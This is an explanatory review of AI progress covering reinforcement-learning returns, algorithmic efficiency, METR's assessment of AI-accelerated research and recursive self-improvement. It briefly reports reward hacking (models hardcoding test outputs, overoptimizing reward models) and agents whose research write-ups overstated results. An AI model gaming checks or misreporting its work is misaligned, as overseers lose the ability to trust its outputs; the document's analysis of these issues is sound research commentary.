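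Zvi Mowshowitz went further in Don't Worry About the Vase, concluding from OpenAI's loss figures that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. His conclusion is compatible with Pachocki's view that such methods mostly harness what pretraining creates, if practice brings large gains only on top of a strong base model. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling several times faster in 2026, so practice wasn't the only major source of gains by then.

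Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether the pace of progress had changed across the whole field. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted the following months. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's estimate of how long a task AI agents can complete, and an index of mathematics tests), progress had clearly sped up since 2023. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

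The fourth measure, an index from the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. In WeirdML, a model must write working code for unusual machine-learning problems in at most five attempts, with no external tools. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of task, which could explain the difference. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

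Epoch AI also cautions that its data can't separate the effects of heavier reinforcement learning, longer answers and more answer-time compute, because they all arrived within a few months of each other. The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so progress on other work may not have accelerated as much.

According to Epoch AI data through June 2026, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 among others. This gap somewhat overstates the contribution of reasoning, because companies now put their best base models into reasoning systems. The last model to set a record among non-reasoning models was GPT-4.5, in February 2025.

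### How returns change with more compute

For a forecast, it matters how quickly the gains shrink as developers do more of this training. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve fitted their results more reliably than the power laws used for pretraining:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the success rate that the model approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

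Suppose a model starts with a 20% success rate and has a ceiling of 60%, a C_mid of 10,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1. It succeeds 24% of the time after 1,000 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000, 56% after 100,000 and 59.6% after a million. The first two tenfold increases in compute each add about 16 percentage points, but the third adds only about 3. A developer who had seen only the first two could easily expect the third to add as much.

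Some flattening is inevitable, because no success rate can exceed 100%. A depends on the model, the training method and the set of problems, so a developer can raise it by changing any of them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, reports that Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and that a larger model matched a smaller one's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Better pretraining and more practice therefore complement each other. Khatri and colleagues measured success on 1,000 held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so their curve doesn't show how far the skills carry over to other work.

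A year later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) pointed out that the plateau usually appears only very late, beyond the compute that most researchers can afford. Before that, a simpler formula, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of percentage points, fits about equally well. Both formulas matched the data almost perfectly within the range used for fitting. Up to twice the compute in that range, their forecasts were highly reliable in mathematics but more variable in coding and planning. Compute may grow a thousandfold in five years, so a formula's accuracy over one doubling is little evidence of its accuracy at the end of that period.

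Practice also can't grow faster than the rest of training indefinitely. When reinforcement learning takes 1% of a model's training compute, a tenfold increase in it raises the total by only 9%. When it takes half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Part of the fast progress since 2024 may therefore be a one-time gain from moving compute into a method that had received very little. The leading companies don't publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders can't tell how much of that gain is left.

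*China's ByteDance discovers new scaling law that could sustain AI boom* (Chen, 2026) describes how researchers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, studied agents' improvement during long tasks. Their EdgeBench benchmark has 134 tasks in areas such as software engineering, scientific discovery and formal mathematics, each of which keeps an agent busy for at least 12 hours. They found that agents' learning speed doubled every three months. This trend presumably compares successive models, since a single task lasts hours rather than months.

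At that rate, learning speed would rise sixteenfold in a year, much faster than the growth in chips, but the rate comes from one company's measure over a short period. An agent can also learn during a task without any change to the model's parameters, by trying something, reading the result and trying again. This is a form of in-context learning. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype*, an edited interview from 2026, Pachocki describes reinforcement learning as a way to teach models to learn in context more efficiently.

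### Does practice teach models anything new?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), a group led from Tsinghua University, questioned whether the gains were as deep as they looked. They compared models before and after this training using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large k shows which problems the model can solve at all. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt has a 92% chance of at least one success in 128.

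Researchers tested open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They compared base models with versions trained further on problems with checkable answers. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

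Average accuracy can rise while the range of solvable problems shrinks. For example, a model might solve problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2% before training, then solve A on 90% of attempts and never solve B afterwards. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 6% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) falls from about 96% to 50%. The training method makes this outcome fairly likely. If the model makes 16 attempts at a time, it initially fails all 16 on B in 72% of cases and learns nothing from them. Meanwhile, its successes on other problems shift it towards approaches that don't work on B.

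Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, since a mathematics checker looks only at the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved from a school-level set. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On programming problems, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very unlikely, the base model also matched or beat the trained one given enough attempts. The base models already wrote long solutions that went back over earlier steps, so training probably made this behaviour more common instead of creating it. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, let a model solve problems that it couldn't solve before.

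A month after this paper, researchers at NVIDIA responded in *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) that the earlier training had been too short and too narrow. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest on tasks where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks where the base model was already good, training still narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

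*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for training on a planned sequence of problems. If a model never solves a hard problem, every attempt gets the same reward, so training on that problem has no effect. Training first on easier problems of the same kind can raise its success rate on the hard one above zero, and it can then start to learn from the hard one.

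The pass@k result is also weaker evidence about long tasks than about short ones, because gains on each step compound. A base model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time completes the task about once in a million attempts, so even a thousand attempts would almost certainly fail. At 95% per step, it completes the task 36% of the time. The model could already do each step, but it can now complete a task that it previously could not complete in practice. Most users also cannot pick the one right answer out of 128.

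Yue and colleagues were probably right about the models they tested, which were small and had practised for a short time on fairly easy problems. They acknowledged that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might bring new abilities. In the 2026 interview, Pachocki said that OpenAI's models had gone from failing at simple mathematics to solving the hardest kind of olympiad problem and moving into research. No one has compared the leading companies' models with their base models in the same way, so it is unknown how much of that ability was already latent after pretraining.

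### How little information each attempt provides

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. If a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts, each reward carries about 0.08 bits on average. Even at the maximum, a 10,000-token attempt at a problem gives one bit, whereas a pretraining text of the same length carries about 28,000 bits at Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, though not all of them are useful.

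R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts (512 at each of 10,400 steps). Its rewards for right answers carried at most one bit per attempt, or about two-thirds of a megabyte in total. That is far too little to teach a model mathematics from nothing, so R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% must have depended heavily on knowledge from pretraining. This fits the view that practice mainly selects among things a model can already do.

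Longer tasks provide less feedback for the compute they use. An agent that works for 12 hours and then passes or fails gets the same single bit of feedback as one that answers a short question, but uses far more compute. Developers can get more feedback from each attempt by choosing problems of medium difficulty or by rewarding progress along the way. Pachocki thinks that teaching models to evaluate partial progress is central to making them work for long periods. He also expects better pretraining to help, because it gives a model a sense of what good unfinished work looks like.

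### Tasks without a reliable checker

Most tasks have no answer that a simple program can check. To let R1 practise general writing and conversation, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers ranked by another of its models, and used it to score R1's answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that too much practice against the reward model led to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task well. DeepSeek used the reward model's scores in only the last 400 steps of the final 1,700-step stage, and it didn't use reward models for reasoning problems.

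Pachocki expects large gains in fields like medicine and law despite this difficulty. In The Transcript Desk's interview, he argued that tasks that are hard to mark have much in common with very long ones. A year-long mathematics project may have a clear goal, but deciding what to do on the first day is open-ended. If companies learn to train models for such projects, the same methods should help with work that has no clear answer. He reported "very encouraging signs" but gave no figures, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the answer.

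Even an automatic checker can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a programming problem comes with ten tests. One attempt solves the problem, and another recognises the ten test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Both pass, so both have the same advantage, and training makes both more likely. If the second approach is easier for the model to find, it can become the model's usual approach. This problem is worse with stronger models because they are better at finding flaws in tests.

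Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each a set of tasks with its own scoring method. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warned that a mistake in just one of them can amplify misbehaviour and a general tendency to seek high scores, and linked some recent incidents to faulty environments. Adding environments lets models practise more kinds of work, but it also creates more chances for scoring errors. Scoring can go wrong in evaluations too. When OpenAI tested o3 with web access, it used a second model to look for attempts that had found the answers online, and counted those attempts as wrong.

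### Problems that models set themselves

Developers also have to keep finding or writing harder problems as a model improves, because it learns nothing from problems that it always solves. AlphaZero avoided this by playing against itself, and several groups have tried similar methods with language models.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model both set and solve puzzles about short programs. The model had to work out a program's output from its input, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fitted several examples of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter ran the code to check the answers. The model got no reward for setting a puzzle if its attempts to solve it all succeeded or all failed. Otherwise, harder puzzles got a higher reward, such as 0.75 for a puzzle it solved on a quarter of its attempts.

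A 7-billion-parameter model practised on programming puzzles that it wrote itself, which were kept near the limit of what it could solve. Its scores on several mathematics tests rose by about 15 percentage points on average, although it had practised only on these puzzles. Nobody supplied the problems, but the model had already been pretrained, so it did not learn from nothing.

R-Zero (2025), by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, did without the interpreter. One copy of a model wrote mathematics questions and another answered each one several times, with the most common answer taken as correct. Scores rose at first, but the questions got harder and the answers less reliable. The share of these answers that were right fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds, so the model was increasingly training on its own mistakes.

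A Python interpreter gives the right output however strange the puzzle, so *Absolute Zero* resembles AlphaZero more closely. But every game of Go is practice at winning Go, while solving a hard programming puzzle may not help a model do anything else. *Absolute Zero* rewards difficulty, whether or not the puzzle is useful. Mathematics suits this kind of training better than most fields, because a proof-checking language such as Lean can verify any proof written in it, including proofs of statements that the model itself proposed. Medicine and law have no equivalent, and an experiment to test a model's idea about a drug can take months.

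## How much progress comes from better algorithms, and can AI find them?

Reinforcement learning is one of many changes in method that have improved models without a larger pretraining run. Researchers measure their combined effect as algorithmic efficiency, or how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If reaching some score took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 and 2.8 × 10²³ in 2025, the requirement fell 36-fold in two years, or sixfold a year. Better data accounts for part of such gains, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the usual name, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer.

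The rate of algorithmic progress matters for forecasts because better algorithms don't require more chips or power stations. If AI systems can also find these algorithms, progress could speed up even while the supply of chips grows slowly.

### Estimating the rate

Comparing models from different years requires a score that means the same thing in both. Few benchmarks provide one, since a test that was hard in 2023 is usually too easy by 2025. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues got round this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together:

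expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. If a is 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 scores 27% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, and a model with a capability of 120 scores 27% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 130. The formula puts the two models 20 points apart even though they have no benchmark in common, as long as enough other models have scores on both benchmarks to fix the difficulties. The ECI uses the same approach.

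Ho and colleagues used a single capability scale to compare the training compute of models that reached the same level in different years. They found that training efficiency improved about sixfold a year. The estimate is rough, partly because many developers don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to guess it.

Other estimates range from half to ten times that rate. A 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023, also by Ho and colleagues, found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is roughly a threefold reduction each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The study covered only pretraining, so it left out later gains from reinforcement learning.

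The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year, with training after pretraining included.

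A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drive this result. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach a score used five times as much compute as it needed, an ordinary model that matches it a year later will look five times as efficient even if algorithms haven't improved. Distillation also reduces the compute needed to catch up. So the higher figures may fairly describe how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after it first appears, but they are a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

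Gains in efficiency and training compute multiply. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, the effect is the same as a 24-fold increase in compute with no change of method. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for 56% of that growth (ln 6 / ln 24).

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Share of growth, if compute grows fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' 2024 study | 3-fold | 44% |
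| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 56% |
| MIRI, low end | 16-fold | 67% |
| MIRI, high end | 60-fold | 75% |

Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, can see Anthropic's own figures. He wrote that some of the 2026 Claude models trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP had advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their compute were typically too high. If outsiders overestimate the compute of new models by a larger proportion than they did for old ones, efficiency has improved faster than they think. Equal proportional errors would cancel out. Kaplan's claim is compatible with every row of the table except the first, but he didn't publish a rate to compare with them.

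### Improvements that only pay off at scale

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This can be consistent with the claim that algorithms dominate, partly because some algorithms help little until a developer has the compute to use them.

The main example is the transformer, which replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, the switch made a huge difference, one that grows with the size of the training run. The Chinchilla correction may be another case. Perhaps developers took two years to notice that they were making their models too large because the mistake mattered little until training runs became enormous.

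In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) of the research organisation Forethought gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who moves from the small ordinary network to the large mixture of experts gets the equivalent of a 400,000-fold increase in compute. If the developer enlarges the run first, compute accounts for a 100,000-fold gain and the new design for a fourfold gain. If the developer changes the design first, compute accounts for about 360,000-fold and the design for only 1.1-fold. Both accounts are correct, so the shares in the table above depend partly on the order in which the changes are counted.

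Compute also helps researchers find better algorithms, because they need it to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a forecasting model in which investment in compute also contributes to algorithmic progress. If that is right, a slowdown in compute would lead to both smaller training runs and fewer algorithmic discoveries. The model assumes that software alone can't produce runaway progress, so it isn't evidence against that possibility.

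### Is AI already speeding up the research?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. Their central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

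METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought that other causes had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and the factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR said the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'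 are.

The shape of the curve is also debatable. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a one-time jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the public models alone could support an argument for a single jump with no acceleration, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. There are only a few unreleased models, and dprkay thinks two of them are probably early or late versions of models that Anthropic did release. If so, they add less evidence than they seem to.

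nostalgebraist offers a different cause. OpenAI's pace had already doubled in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and nobody credited coding agents for that, because they weren't yet good enough. nostalgebraist asks why the second doubling shouldn't have the same cause as the first, with reinforcement learning simply arriving later at Anthropic. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should by now be moving at four times its original rate, and it isn't.

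This explains the public data at least as well as METR's account does, and METR partly agrees with it, since it thinks other factors helped start the acceleration. The timing is a difficulty, because Claude 3.7 could already reason at length when it came out in February 2025, about eight months before the acceleration. METR also saw internal measures of Anthropic's reinforcement learning and still concluded that AI was the main cause, though its reasons are redacted.

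A new training method should raise the pace of progress once, whereas help from AI should keep raising it as the AI improves. OpenAI provides the better test because it has already had its gain from reinforcement learning. A second acceleration in its capability scores would favour METR's explanation, but none had appeared by the end of 2026.

### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. The company also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

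A 45-fold increase in code raises research output by less than 45-fold, because coding is only part of a researcher's work. If code and everything else a researcher does contribute equally, and only the code increases, output rises by a factor of the square root of 45, or 6.7. Even that figure assumes each line is worth as much as before, but models tend to write longer programs than people do, and people ask for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand.

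Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction, from METR's result to how much it implies researchers have sped up. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. The rates used above illustrate her argument. Before the acceleration, compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, which together gave 24-fold growth. Twice that pace is 24², or 576-fold growth a year. Compute still grows only fourfold, so efficiency has to grow 144-fold, which is about 2.8 times its old pace (6^2.77 ≈ 144).

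Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress 2.8 times faster takes about eight times the labour (2.8²). Cotra raises this to very roughly tenfold because the easiest discoveries are made first. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If it is 1.4, METR's figure for all developers, instead of 2, the same steps imply that researchers work about three times as fast. The staff reports are also weak support. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) thought that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. In METR's own trial in early 2025, experienced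 programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about as much.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. In early November the company said in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that it already had. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build rather than on what current models had done. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already passed an early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Few people outside the companies had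 expected such a speed-up so soon. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

### Can AI do research on its own?

METR's other measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's original estimate, in 2025, was seven months. If the faster trend held for another year, the horizon would grow tenfold, to about seven working weeks.

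Most of those tasks are in software and have answers that METR can check. Kinniment and colleagues also tried tasks that call for judgment. Models did much worse on these, though they are improving there too. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

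Two other groups tested whole research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. That method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch AI chose models that had not been exposed to the paper on this method, let them run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and measured how much of the human method's gain they achieved. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method, so they weren't really inventing it.

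In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work, because they knew the problems well and their grading would avoid the noise of ordinary peer review. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers.

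Three research problems are a small sample, and Anthropic's researchers use newer, unreleased models. The agents also worked alone in the tests, while at Anthropic people choose the problems and notice when a result looks wrong. So AI could be speeding up Anthropic's research a great deal while failing both tests.

How much agents can speed up research depends on how much of the work is engineering. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 for engineering and 20 for judgment (choosing what to try and interpreting the results). If agents make the engineering 20 times as fast, the project takes 24 days, about a quarter of the original time. Even instant engineering would leave 20 days. Cotra's tenfold speed-up requires either that judgment took up less than a tenth of researchers' time before agents, or that AI has made judgment faster as well. The results from Epoch AI and from Kirgis and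 colleagues make the second possibility hard to believe for models of mid-2026, which is a reason to suspect the true speed-up is below ten.

### Would the improvements feed on themselves?

If better models speed up research, and research produces better models, progress could keep accelerating. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Kaplan wrote that developers must avoid letting it happen without human oversight. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three links. A more capable model does more research labour, which increases the total research effort, and the extra effort produces a more capable model. The question is whether the loop strengthens or weakens with each cycle if the supply of chips stays fixed.

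Economists' models of this loop depend on a quantity called r:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

If AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it, then each doubling takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. The doublings come faster and faster if r is above 1, but if it is below 1 they take longer each time and the acceleration fades.

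The estimates of algorithmic progress imply values of r on both sides of 1. If research inputs have been growing fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, r is ln 6 / ln 4, or 1.29. If the first doubling then took three months, the next would take 2.6 and the one after that 2.2. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into 21 months, but the process would hit some limit long before then. If efficiency has been growing threefold instead, r is 0.79, and the doublings would take 3, 3.6 and 4.3 months. Nobody outside the companies knows the growth of efficiency or of research inputs well enough to say which case applies.

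Improvements that need scale make r look higher than it would be in such a loop, because past estimates of efficiency include the benefit of training on ever more compute. Davidson illustrates this with another invented example. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tries the new methods at the 2025 scale, the old ones would need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. That correction would lower an r of 1.29 to about 1. Davidson thinks the real correction is smaller, because companies probably make these comparisons every few months, when compute has grown less.

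A shortage of compute for experiments could weaken the link between labour and research effort. METR's result is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps without faster growth in compute. Davidson points out that the result doesn't test a more moderate view, that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace, which he finds more plausible. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones.

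There may also be ways around a compute shortage. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a slower loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which developers spend on more compute. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. The loop still depends on how fast factories can make chips.

Returns to research fall as researchers use up the easier ideas, and faster research uses them up faster. Cotra explains that before AI contributed much, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more compute. Human staff can't grow much faster than before, so even holding progress at double the old rate over the next few years would require better and better AI researchers.

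The work that models do worst may slow the loop most. Loss and benchmark scores are easy to measure, so developers can train models to find methods that improve them. It is hard to measure whether a research direction is worth two years of work, and reinforcement learning has so far offered little help with that judgment. As AI takes over the work that is easy to check, the other work takes up a larger share of the remaining time, as in the 100-day project.

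METR's assessment led Davidson to expect full automation of AI research sooner than he had before. He also thinks it somewhat more likely that progress would then keep accelerating, though he says it "could still go either way". He wants companies to publish how well their new methods perform at the previous year's scale, which would let outsiders estimate r for the case where the supply of chips stays constant.

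## Will one general model replace systems trained for each task?

Larger training runs, practice and better algorithms mostly improve a small number of general models. How widely those gains spread depends on how many tasks these models can take over from specialized systems. In language, they have taken over most of them. Until about 2018, a developer who wanted to translate text or sort reviews collected a labelled dataset for that task and trained a separate network on it. BERT and the first GPT gave developers a shared starting point, but each new task still took thousands of labelled examples, and sometimes hundreds of thousands, according to the paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020).

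### One task, three ways

Suppose the restaurant chain from earlier wants to label this review as happy or unhappy: "The sprouts were cold, but the waiter replaced them at once."

In zero-shot use, the prompt contains only an instruction and the review. The model might give "happy" a probability of 0.30 and "unhappy" 0.25, with the other 0.45 spread over words like "mixed", because the prompt has no examples showing what form the answer should take. Software that compares only the two labels divides 0.30 by their total of 0.55 and picks "happy" with a probability of about 55%.

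In few-shot use, the chain puts perhaps 20 labelled reviews before the new one. If some of them describe a mistake that the staff fixed, and all of those are labelled "happy", the model might now give "happy" a probability of 0.9. In one-shot use, the model gets a single example.

Suppose the chain labels 2,000 reviews and fine-tunes the model on them. At 60 tokens a review, three passes come to 360,000 tokens. The 20 examples in the few-shot prompt add 1,200 tokens to every review the model sorts. A token takes about three times as much computation in training as in use, so fine-tuning takes about as much computation as processing the examples for 900 reviews (3 × 360,000/1,200). Fine-tuning therefore saves computation for a chain with a million reviews, though less if the provider stores and reuses its processing of the examples. If the chain often changes its definition of a happy review,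 it is better off editing the prompt.

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset also has a risk that Brown and colleagues pointed out. If most of the unhappy reviews come from one branch, the model may learn to recognize the branch's name instead of the customer's mood.

### The GPT-3 experiment

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested them on more than two dozen datasets without changing any parameters. Their prompts could hold 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples. These are the percentages of correct answers on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions:

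| Parameters | No examples | One example | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 1.8 | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| 760 million | 4.3 | 8.5 | 15.9 |
| 2.7 billion | 7.9 | 14.5 | 24.8 |
| 13 billion | 8.2 | 19.0 | 33.5 |
| 175 billion | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |

The benefit of 64 examples grew from under 4 percentage points to 27. Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models may be better at learning from a prompt, since the benefit also grew with model size on many other tests. But the examples multiplied the score by roughly three to four at every size, and 64 questions about other subjects can't supply the answer to the next one. So the examples may mostly have shown what kind of answer was expected, and the larger models had learned more answers.

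That reading doesn't fit the results on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. The examples lowered the smallest model's score from 42.7% to 22.0% but raised the largest model's from 76.2% to 86.4%. Their fill-in-the-blank format indicates that exactly one word is missing, a cue the largest model could use but the smallest couldn't.

In 2020, fine-tuned systems still usually outperformed general models. On WebQuestions, GPT-3 given 64 examples beat a fine-tuned 11-billion-parameter model, which scored 37.4%, but not a version of that model with extra training for such questions, which scored 44.7%. GPT-3 also struggled to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

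### How can a model learn without changing?

One account of how models use earlier text starts from attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Suppose a text mentions "Chef Okafor". A head in an early layer marks each token with the one before it, so "Okafor" is marked "Chef". When "Chef" appears again, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses that mark to locate "Okafor" and makes it more likely to come next. Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), found that induction heads form abruptly early in training, just as models get much better at using earlier text. Removing the heads from small models removed most of that ability, but the evidence for large models was only correlational.

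Copying words can't fully explain few-shot learning, since sorting a new review requires applying the rule behind the examples. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), found that few-shot performance depended more on a different set of heads, which carry a compact code for the task, than on induction heads. Many of these heads had started out as induction heads during training.

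Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that the model infers which of its pretraining tasks the prompt resembles. Suppose a model initially assigns a 90% probability to the rule that "happy" refers to the customer's mood and 10% to the rule that it refers to hot food. The prompt then includes an example of a delighted customer with cold soup, labeled "unhappy". That label has a probability of 0.05 under the mood rule and 0.95 under the food rule, so the probability of the food rule rises to 0.095/(0.045 + 0.095), or 68%. A second such example raises it to 98%.

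Sewon Min and colleagues found support for this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). Replacing the labels in a prompt's examples with random ones hardly hurt performance on many tasks, which suggests that the examples served mainly to identify a familiar task. But in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues consistently reversed the labels. Small models mostly stuck to the usual meanings, while large models followed the reversed labels, so large models do learn from the labels they are given.

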